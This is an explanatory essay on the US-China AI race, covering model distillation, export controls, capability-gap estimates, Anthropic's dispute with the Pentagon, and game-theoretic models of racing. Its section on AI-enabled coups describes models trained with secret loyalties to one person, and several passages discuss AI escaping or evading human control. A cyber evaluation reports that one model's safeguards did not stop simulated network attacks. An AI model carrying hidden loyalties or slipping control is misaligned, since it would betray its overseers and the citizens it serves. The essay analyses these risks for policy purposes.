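In a spring 2026 memorandum, NSTM-4, the White House accused foreign groups based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, and called on agencies and AI companies to share intelligence and coordinate their defences. In September, three American security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July,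 according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

They have a point, since developers everywhere use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. The complaint is about distilling a competitor's model without permission, which American companies forbid in their terms of service. The law is less clear, and Anthropic wants Congress to declare the practice illegal. Even if Congress did, a company that sells access to its model would still be selling the answers a copier needs, and would still have to tell copiers from heavy customers.

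Stealing a model's weights would give a rival the whole model at once, and the weights take up little space. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). At one byte per parameter, its weights would take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fit on a portable hard drive. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of some models, but BIS removed that control in November 2026. The change probably makes little difference to security, because licence requirements don't prevent theft and developers have to protect the weights themselves.

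### Allies and customers

The United States can't control the supply chain by itself. Anthropic argues that China won't be able to make enough good chips without the extreme-ultraviolet machines that only ASML sells, but it also wants governments to restrict older machines and their servicing. Washington needs the Netherlands and Japan to cooperate on those restrictions. The MATCH Act, which a House committee has approved, would seek to align allied controls on chip-making tools with American ones. Bills in the Senate would go further and compel allies to match them.

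The United States has also tried a friendlier approach, launching Pax Silica in December 2025 with partners including Japan and South Korea. It is a non-binding declaration on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI, and allies may find it easy to sign because it requires little of them. Export controls on chipmaking tools, however, make ASML and its Japanese competitors lose sales in China, which is presumably why some senators don't want to rely on persuasion.

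Supporters of a democratic lead want to encourage sales of American AI abroad, but the November rule makes these sales harder in some countries. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report the sales, so an American cloud company can build a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can. This helps American exports but may displease Malaysia.

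### How far behind are Chinese models?

From 2023 to December 2025, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, according to the research group Epoch AI. The gap varied between four and 14 months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models for the US government, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind (CAISI 2026).

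CAISI's method gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*θ*−*δ*)). CAISI then finds the values of *θ* and *δ* that best fit the results. On its scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means that GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 performed at the level of GPT-5, which was eight months old.

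In DeepSeek's own tests, its model matched American models that were only two months old. DeepSeek's estimate differs from CAISI's mostly because the two chose different tests. On one mathematics contest, DeepSeek V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On an unpublished test of translating software from one programming language to another, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI works for a government that wants to be ahead, but its estimate is more reliable because it chose its tests before it saw the results, and DeepSeek's developers couldn't have trained on the unpublished ones.

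Percentages make the gap look much smaller. Stanford University's AI Index found a 2.7% difference between the top American and Chinese models in March 2026, as Caixin Global (2026) reported. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a website where people choose the better of two answers. Arena's scores work like chess ratings and have no natural zero, so a percentage difference between them means very little.

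The size of the gap also depends on the task. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the company's own tests showed it beating OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, found that it was behind the best American models at cyberattack. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a test on flaws in the Chrome browser's software, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of 41 flaws. These results matter more than general rankings to anyone who fears that a lead in AI will become a lead in cyberwar.

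All these estimates compare models that testers could use, so they don't count any lead that American companies have in models they hold back from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

A lead measured in months is easier to interpret if one knows how fast AI is improving. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. It measures length by how long a skilled person would need, and counts a task as within reach if the model succeeds half the time. At that rate, a seven-month lead is about 1.94 doublings (7 ÷ 3.6), so the leader can complete tasks about 3.8 times (2^1.94) as long as the follower can. If the leader can do tasks that take a person 27 hours, about the longest METR has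 measured in public models, the follower can do tasks of about seven hours.

| Lead | Ratio of task lengths | Follower's limit when the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 | 12.5 hours |
| 7 months | 3.8 | 7 hours |
| 12 months | 10 | 2.7 hours |
| 24 months | about 100 | 16 minutes |

This helps explain why Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months. The calculation assumes that both sides improve at the same rate, and it can't be applied directly to armies or economies because METR's tasks are largely about software. It also depends heavily on the pace of progress. If the doubling time were seven months, a seven-month lead would mean only a twofold difference.

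### Why have they stayed close?

Chinese developers have managed this with much less computing power. Anthropic cites a study which estimates that if the United States tightened its controls, it would have about 11 times as much as China's AI sector. Anthropic favours that policy, and the ratio would presumably be smaller without it. Anthropic puts Huawei's chip output in 2026 at 4% of Nvidia's, while Fudan University reports that Chinese-made AI chips had more than 41% of China's market in 2025. These figures can both be right, because the second counts shipments in a country where Nvidia can sell very little, and a large number of weak chips may not add up to much computing power.

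Anthropic attributes much of China's success to smuggling, renting and distillation, along with talented researchers. Others give Chinese companies more credit. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading developers in the United States and "a rotating cast of dozens" in China. Restrictions on one Chinese developer would matter less if another could take its place. The German broadcaster DW reports that the chip shortage led Chinese companies to concentrate on cheaper, "good enough" models. CAISI's tests give this some support, since DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

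The disagreement matters because American policy can only take away what China gets from America. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the AI capabilities China gets from its own chips, talent and data from those it gets from American sources, including espionage and everyday use of American models in research. They single out distillation because it may have a large effect and looks relatively easy to stop. Reuters found no agreement on how large the effect is. An American official called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

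It is hard to tell from the record so far how well the controls have worked. They have been in force for the whole period Epoch AI measured, and nobody knows what Chinese companies would have built with unlimited Nvidia chips. Anthropic points out that Chinese AI executives complain about a shortage of computing power. That is good evidence that the controls hurt, though executives whose models are behind also have a reason to blame a shortage.

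The November rule should provide a better test. If rented chips and distillation explain most of China's success, the gap should grow well beyond its usual size in 2027 as Washington acts against both. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a figure of up to nine months for the gap. That would be a small gain for the United States, only two months above the average since 2023 and well below the old maximum of 14.

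### Do the controls backfire?

Critics argue that chip controls push China to build its own chip industry, which will make the controls useless. There are signs of this. DeepSeek V4 can run on Huawei's Ascend chips, and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC is expanding its advanced production. China's share of Nvidia's revenue has fallen from more than 20% to around 5%, according to figures that Fudan University cites. Trump said in May that China had turned down Nvidia's H200 chip because "they want to develop their own".

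Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before 2022, through its Made in China 2025 plan and a national investment fund. Despite this spending, Chinese companies still can't make extreme-ultraviolet machines or produce enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Bessent likewise thinks China's chips are "probably many years behind".

The reply is convincing about Beijing's motives but less so about demand. A new chipmaker needs customers who will put up with an inferior product while it learns to make a better one, and Washington gives Huawei those customers by keeping Nvidia's best chips out of China. How much this matters depends on when powerful AI arrives. If it takes three years, the controls probably set China back more than they help its chipmakers learn. If it takes 15, China may by then have a strong chip industry that the United States helped to create.

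The controls also strain relations with China. The day after BIS published its November rule, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Worries about China's reaction may already have weakened enforcement. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had delayed action on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" between the two countries. Trump and Xi still met the week the rule was published and, by Bessent's account, agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

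### Models that anyone can download

Even a secure lead over China wouldn't keep advanced AI from everyone else. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been only about four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's index. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a Mozilla report that also puts the Chinese models about four months behind the American frontier, at a much lower price. Anyone can download open-weight models, including criminals and governments that neither the US nor China trusts.

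Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed an entire simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would usually be harder to break into. The best closed American models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten, but their developers can block users who misuse them. Moonshot can't do that once people have downloaded the weights. Export controls can at best delay the next model of this kind by limiting China's computing power. Anthropic noted in May that Chinese developers seemed to be keeping their best models private, which would reduce the danger, but two months later Moonshot announced that it would let anyone download Kimi K3.

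## Would a lead held by democracies stay under democratic control?

If a democracy led in AI, a small number of officials and executives would control the best models. Supporters of a democratic lead assume that voters would have some say over how the country used its AI, but the usual restraints on leaders work because leaders need other people's cooperation. A president needs soldiers to follow orders, analysts to read intercepted messages and civil servants to carry out policies, and any of them can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. Obedient AI systems would free elected leaders from this constraint, just as Amodei and Aschenbrenner warn they would free dictators.

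### Which checks would AI weaken?

The cost of labour has probably limited mass surveillance as much as the law has. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei thinks the US government could record every conversation in a public place without violating the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. Until now it would have struggled to sort through so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens. If he is right about the Fourth Amendment, judges could not use it to stop the recording.

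Autonomous weapons could weaken the check that soldiers provide when they refuse to fire. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. Armed drones would refuse such an order only if their designers had built them to. Amodei's main fear is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button", so a handful could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

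Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, has examined how a small group might use AI to seize power. Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, discusses three routes with him:

- **Military coup:** plotters subvert armed forces that already exist and have come to rely on AI.
- **Self-built hard power:** a private group creates its own AI-controlled forces.
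- **Autocratisation:** elected leaders use AI to dismantle the checks on their power.

A company that wanted a private army would need factories, materials and a long time without being noticed, so Bauschard's objection that a better model isn't enough to conquer a country applies here too. An elected leader already has an army and would mainly need software to replace the officials who object. Courts and legislatures would still exist, but they rely on officials to carry out their decisions. Autocratisation therefore looks like the nearest danger, although no AI-enabled coup has yet occurred against which to test this analysis.

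Davidson also worries about secret loyalties. Someone with access to a model's training could make it serve one person while appearing to serve everybody, and a government might then install it in its army without knowing about the hidden loyalty. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson and his Forethought colleagues Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar propose that developers and governments set rules against AI helping with a coup and train models to follow them. They also propose that auditors look for hidden loyalties and that several independent groups have access to the strongest capabilities, so that none has a monopoly.

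Giving more groups access to advanced AI makes a coup harder, but it also gives foreign spies more targets, which makes the lead easier to lose. Training military AI to refuse illegal orders is difficult because somebody has to decide in advance what counts as illegal, and commanders won't want a weapon that might refuse a legal order by mistake.

People in other democracies would have no vote in the country that held the lead. A government can normally protect itself from a foreign supplier by regulating it or switching to another, but neither helps much if all the best models come from the United States and its government can cut off access. This would matter most in a dispute with the United States. Denmark is an American ally with no leading AI developer, and the United States has threatened to take Greenland from it by force, as Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*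 points out.

### Amodei's limits

Amodei ranks democracies second among the groups that might use AI to seize or entrench power, behind only the Chinese Communist Party. He compares an armed democracy to an immune system, which protects the body but sometimes attacks it. He still wants to arm democracies, because he sees no other way to resist autocracies. His rule is that they should use AI for national defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He applies it as follows:

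- Governments may never use AI for mass surveillance of their own people or for mass propaganda. He would support new civil-liberties laws and perhaps a constitutional amendment.
- They may use autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy, which could help to defend countries such as Ukraine, but only with great caution. Branches of government other than the executive might need to oversee them directly.
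- The public should watch AI companies closely, since they could use their products to manipulate millions of users. Companies could promise not to stockpile weapons, or to let one person use huge amounts of computing power without oversight.
- States should build an international taboo against the worst abuses and treat some of them as crimes against humanity.

The rule is clearest about what a government does to its own citizens. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* notes that Amodei wants democracies to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A government that builds such tools for use abroad will also have them at home. The Decoder adds that Anthropic supplies its AI model, Claude, through Palantir, whose products help US immigration officers track down migrants. That doesn't show that the officers use Claude, but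 it does show how little control a developer may have once its model is part of someone else's system.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Amodei wants lawmakers to set these limits. In 2026, his company, Anthropic, tried to hold the Pentagon to two of them by contract. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, officials demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to fight without human control, and that existing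 law didn't anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose. The wording still mattered because "all lawful uses" leaves the law as the only limit. If Amodei is right about the Fourth Amendment, recording every conversation on the street could be a lawful use.

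On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare the company a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could force it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred all military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal supply chain risk designation on March 3. The next morning, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the case against Anthropic, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

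The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | August 27, 2026: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25, 2026: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement law that targets sabotage by an "adversary" | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
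| Main reasoning | Officials illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism and gave it no hearing first | The Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude might be unreliable in operations |
| Next step | The government said it would appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

The sabotage claim was weak, and the government largely abandoned it in court. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, but the company can't change a model once the Pentagon has installed it, or see what the Pentagon asks it. Anthropic therefore had no technical way to enforce its restrictions or to find out whether the Pentagon was obeying them, so the restrictions could have achieved little.

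The Pentagon had a better argument about reliability. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him that officials would need to call the company for permission, in real time, for an exception to one of the bans. No commander would want to depend on that call. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, argues that Lin gave too little weight to this kind of uncertainty. The appeals court's majority likewise thought that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, answered that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a supply-chain risk under the law. Unreliability is a good reason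 for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but it isn't a reason to make a firm that sells boots to the army stop using Claude in its accounts department.

Hegseth also argued on democratic grounds that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", should decide how the armed forces fight. He has a point, since nobody elected Amodei, who himself counts AI companies among the dangers of AI. But the public hadn't voted for AI surveillance either. Congress could settle the matter by law, and until it does, companies and officials will bargain over it in private contracts.

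As of November 20, the full appeals court had not decided whether to take the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects that it will, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. In a petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the September decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Seventeen former officials from both parties support a rehearing, according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (2026).

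By June, without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. One company's refusal can't restrain a government that can buy from several others. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break, reportedly with a "safety layer". In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract.

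Anthropic's refusal suggests that it meant what it said about limits. Michael thought the company was using the talks for publicity, and its stand may have won it some customers. But that publicity would have been expensive, since Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

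### Good democracies and bad autocracies

Some critics reject the comparison between democracies and autocracies that underlies the argument for a democratic lead. The essay in Current Affairs calls Amodei's worldview childlike. It argues that a government's repression falls on its own people, so other countries should ask whether a state is aggressive, not whether it is autocratic. The essay judges that the United States does badly by that test, citing the invasion of Vietnam, the overthrow of foreign governments, the wars after September 11 and the seizure of Venezuela's president. It finds nothing comparable in China's record and concludes that Washington should work with Beijing through international institutions.

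The essay is right that a country can hold free elections and still attack others. It is less convincing about China, partly because it never mentions Taiwan, which Beijing claims and has not ruled out taking by force. The United States has also had far more opportunity to use force abroad because it has been the strongest military power for decades. China's restraint while it was weaker is weak evidence of how it would behave with a decisive lead in AI. Doubts about America are therefore a reason to worry about anyone having such a lead, including a powerful international body.

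Supporters of a democratic lead can reply that imperfect accountability is better than none. Amodei admits that the safeguards in some democracies are eroding, but autocracies have far fewer. The Pentagon dispute gives this reply some support, because it is hard to imagine a Chinese developer publicly refusing the People's Liberation Army and then winning in court. A president and his defence secretary tried to punish a company for its criticism. The company sued, and a judge published officials' emails and ruled in the company's favour. Employees of two competitors, OpenAI and Google, filed a brief supporting the company, as did 149 former judges.

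But the courts were slow. Lin ruled six months after Trump's order, when the Pentagon had nearly finished replacing Claude. METR estimated in November 2026 that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would roughly triple in six months (2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2). If an executive used AI to take power quickly, there might be nobody left to enforce a court ruling that came six months later.

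American accountability also protects foreigners less than it protects Americans. Anthropic's contract terms banned mass surveillance of Americans but allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. A Brazilian can't vote in either the United States or China. She might still prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, because American courts and newspapers can expose what their government does abroad, but she would have good reason to judge both countries by how they treat foreigners.

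## Does racing for the lead raise the risk of catastrophe?

Chinese officials can't be sure whether the United States wants a lead in AI to protect itself or to dominate them, and American officials have the same doubt about China. Political scientists call this problem the *security dilemma*. When one state acts to make itself safer, its rival feels less safe and responds in kind, and both may end up worse off even if neither wanted a fight. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, note that the dilemma is especially bad when nobody can tell offensive tools from defensive ones. This applies to AI, since the same model can serve both purposes.

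Whether a security dilemma ends in a race depends on what each side thinks it could gain by racing and what harm it thinks a race could cause.

### Two games

Abraham and colleagues, writing for RAND, imagine two countries that each choose between careful and rushed development of AGI. The country that develops it first receives a payoff *A*, and the other receives a smaller payoff *B*. If either rushes, both lose an amount *c*, which stands for the added danger of war, misuse or loss of control. Countries that make the same choice have equal chances of winning. A careful country has a smaller chance, *x*, of beating one that rushes.

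Suppose that *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is ¼. If the shared cost is 1, the countries are in a *prisoner's dilemma* (the American payoff comes first in each cell):

| Cost of 1 | China is careful | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US is careful** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **US races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

The United States gets a higher payoff by racing whether China holds back (7 rather than 6) or races (5 rather than 3). China faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 5 each, although they could have had 6 each if both had held back.

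A shared cost of 4 turns the game into a *stag hunt*, which takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but may each run off after a hare:

| Cost of 4 | China is careful | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US is careful** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now neither country wants to race if the other is careful. Each still wants to race if the other does, so the game can end with both racing or both being careful. This happens when the cost exceeds (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*), the extra reward a country can expect from racing alone, which is 2 in this example.

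A stag hunt therefore makes an agreement possible but doesn't guarantee one. With the payoffs in the second table, the United States should be careful only if it thinks China is at least 50% likely to be careful too. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the same game with a much bigger reward for cooperation: 10 if both sides hold back, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same. They conclude that an agreement could hold even if inspectors didn't catch every violation. That's correct in principle, but the confidence a state needs depends on payoffs that nobody has measured.

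### Which beliefs lead to which game?

Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety campaigners, argues that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent in AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but switching on a superintelligence already counts as using it. And a country that kept its promise not to build one couldn't retaliate after the other side had won. Ash thinks this makes an agreement hopeless unless the chance of doom is well above 50%.

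*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, shows where Ash's 50% threshold comes from. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the harm if the winner loses control of its AI, and *q* the probability that it does. If neither side builds, both get 0. Breaking the agreement is then worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is negative if *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). The threshold is 50% if losing control is exactly as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

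Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25%, which also includes deliberate misuse, would put the world in a stag hunt if he thinks doom is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. Someone who shares LeCun's estimate of 0% should race whatever the other side does. Only the beliefs of the people in charge count, and they may not weigh the outcomes as a philosopher would. One reader of the post pointed out that an ageing leader might see superintelligence as a chance to live almost forever.

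How bad it would be to lose doesn't affect this threshold, because a state deciding whether to break a working agreement isn't yet afraid of losing. The post presents this as an answer to Ash, but it's only a partial one. A state that fears losing will demand more proof that its rival is complying, so the fear can still prevent an agreement from starting.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, use a more detailed model in which one state can be ahead. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, while a state that pauses to make its AI safe has none and may still win. They measure the cost of losing control, *C*, against the value of a safe win. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results:

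| Cost of losing control (*C*) | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause, whatever they expect |

The results change if one state has a lead of 0.2, on a scale where racing is worth 0.15. The leader will pause once *C* reaches 1.4, even if its rival keeps racing, but the follower will race against a paused leader until *C* reaches 3.6. If *C* is 2, for example, the leader pauses to make its AI safe and the follower uses the time to catch up. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to use part of its lead to make its AI safe.

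Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see loss of control over AI as harmful, which would make a pause more likely. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls, the safety institutes governments have founded since 2023 and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. But Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and voters' fears don't always become policy. Two of the seven authors also work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. That's a reason to be careful with their reading of the trend, though it doesn't affect the mathematics.

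How soon countries expect AGI also matters, because a belief that it is near can make them either more reckless or more cautious. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose again each round until one of them develops AGI. Careful development may bring higher returns in the meantime, which can be enough to keep both sides careful even in a prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs in the first table, the extra return has to be only 0.11 per round if the chance of AGI in each round is 10%, but 4 if the chance is 80%. In the stag hunt, a higher chance of AGI in each round favors caution, because the catastrophe is also closer. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) likewise finds that risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

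### A model of the race

In these games, a country either races or doesn't. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, instead let each team decide how much safety to give up. Their model works as follows:

- Each team has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
- Each team chooses a safety effort, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
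- A team's score is its capability minus its safety effort, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
- The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team builds a safe AI. The number *e* is the *enmity* between the teams. At 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

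Take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the gap between them Δ. If the leader chooses safety effort *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own effort to just below *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, because that is its chance of building a safe AI. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It will accept defeat as long as

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

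The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing the race, so its safety effort is the smaller of 1 and Δ/*e*. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula with only a brief explanation.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety effort is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. The follower expects a payoff of 0.2 whether it undercuts the leader (0.4 − 0.2) or accepts defeat (0.4 × 0.5). If the leader were any more careful, the follower would do better by undercutting it. A lead of 0.5 would remove the risk. If the lead stays at 0.2 but enmity rises to 1, the risk is 80%.

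| Risk of disaster | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.2 | Lead of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity of 0.25 | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| Enmity of 1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |

Supporters of a democratic lead are right that a team with a bigger lead can be more careful. Supporters of coordination are also right that rivals who fear each other less will take fewer risks. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through joint projects and shared discoveries.

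But a policy can change both the lead and enmity at once. Suppose that export controls increase America's lead from 0.2 to 0.3, but also anger China and raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.75. The leader's safety effort is still 0.4, so the controls have not improved safety. To reduce the risk, a policy has to increase the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. Nobody can say whether the American controls have done so, because there is no way to convert a lead of seven months into a number on this scale.

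More competitors usually raise the risk. If enmity and the maximum capability are both 1, and all teams know their relative positions, the average risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. A race among several American companies may therefore be dangerous even if China is far behind. Merging the companies would reduce this danger, but it would also concentrate power.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can increase the danger. With two teams, enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, there is no risk if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both teams know both capabilities. A leader has the most reason to cut corners when it knows its rival is close behind. Public comparisons of American and Chinese models could have this effect. But Armstrong and colleagues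 admit that secrecy makes it harder to build trust, and an agreement needs a different kind of information, about whether each side is keeping its promises.

### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues' simple model assumes that safety work always slows a team down, although some safety research may also make AI more useful. It also assumes that all the teams feel the same enmity towards each other, and that none of them can spy on a rival, attack it or sign an agreement with it. Abraham and colleagues add that the model doesn't account for the incentives behind each team's decision to invest.

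The model probably understates how bad a disaster would be. It scores a disaster at 0, which is no worse than a rival's success at full enmity. If each side instead scores a disaster at −*C*, the same comparison gives a safety effort of Δ(1 + *C*)/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. In the first example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the risk would disappear if both sides scored a disaster at −1.5. Persuading both governments that a disaster would be terrible may therefore reduce the risk as much as a much longer lead would.

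### The Manhattan Trap

The model also leaves out war, the first danger Katzke and Futerman discuss. They try to argue against racing using the assumptions behind it. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They then ask what a rival would do if it saw an American project nearing success.

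A nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent would have a reason to strike data centres or chip factories first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no reason to race. The United States might hide the project, but a project that large would be very hard to hide. Or China might think it could still win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Tighter security wouldn't solve the problem either, because stopping spies from stealing the technology and erasing the lead would give China a stronger reason to attack.

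They argue similarly that the sudden jump in ability that a decisive advantage requires would also leave developers the least time to check that their methods of control still worked. And an AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would be extremely dangerous if it escaped. The third danger they describe is that a few people would control the winner's AI and could use it against their own democracy, as Davidson fears.

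This is a good argument against Aschenbrenner, who expects both a decisive advantage and a very fast jump in AI ability. It is weaker against people who want a general lead in technology, which Katzke and Futerman agree a country can pursue without racing to superintelligence. It also doesn't show that a rational state would always hold back. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. A government that thought either outcome would be fatal would build it. An agreement could change that decision only by reducing the chance that China builds superintelligence to below 10%.

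The risk of a deliberate attack may also be smaller than Katzke and Futerman suggest. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over another's apparently harmless research, and they point out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They take the danger more seriously if an explosion in AI's abilities is clearly under way, since the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They also describe ways a war could start by accident. A weaker state might automate its nuclear launch decisions, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. A government might enter a crisis unaware that a rival had already hacked its weapons.

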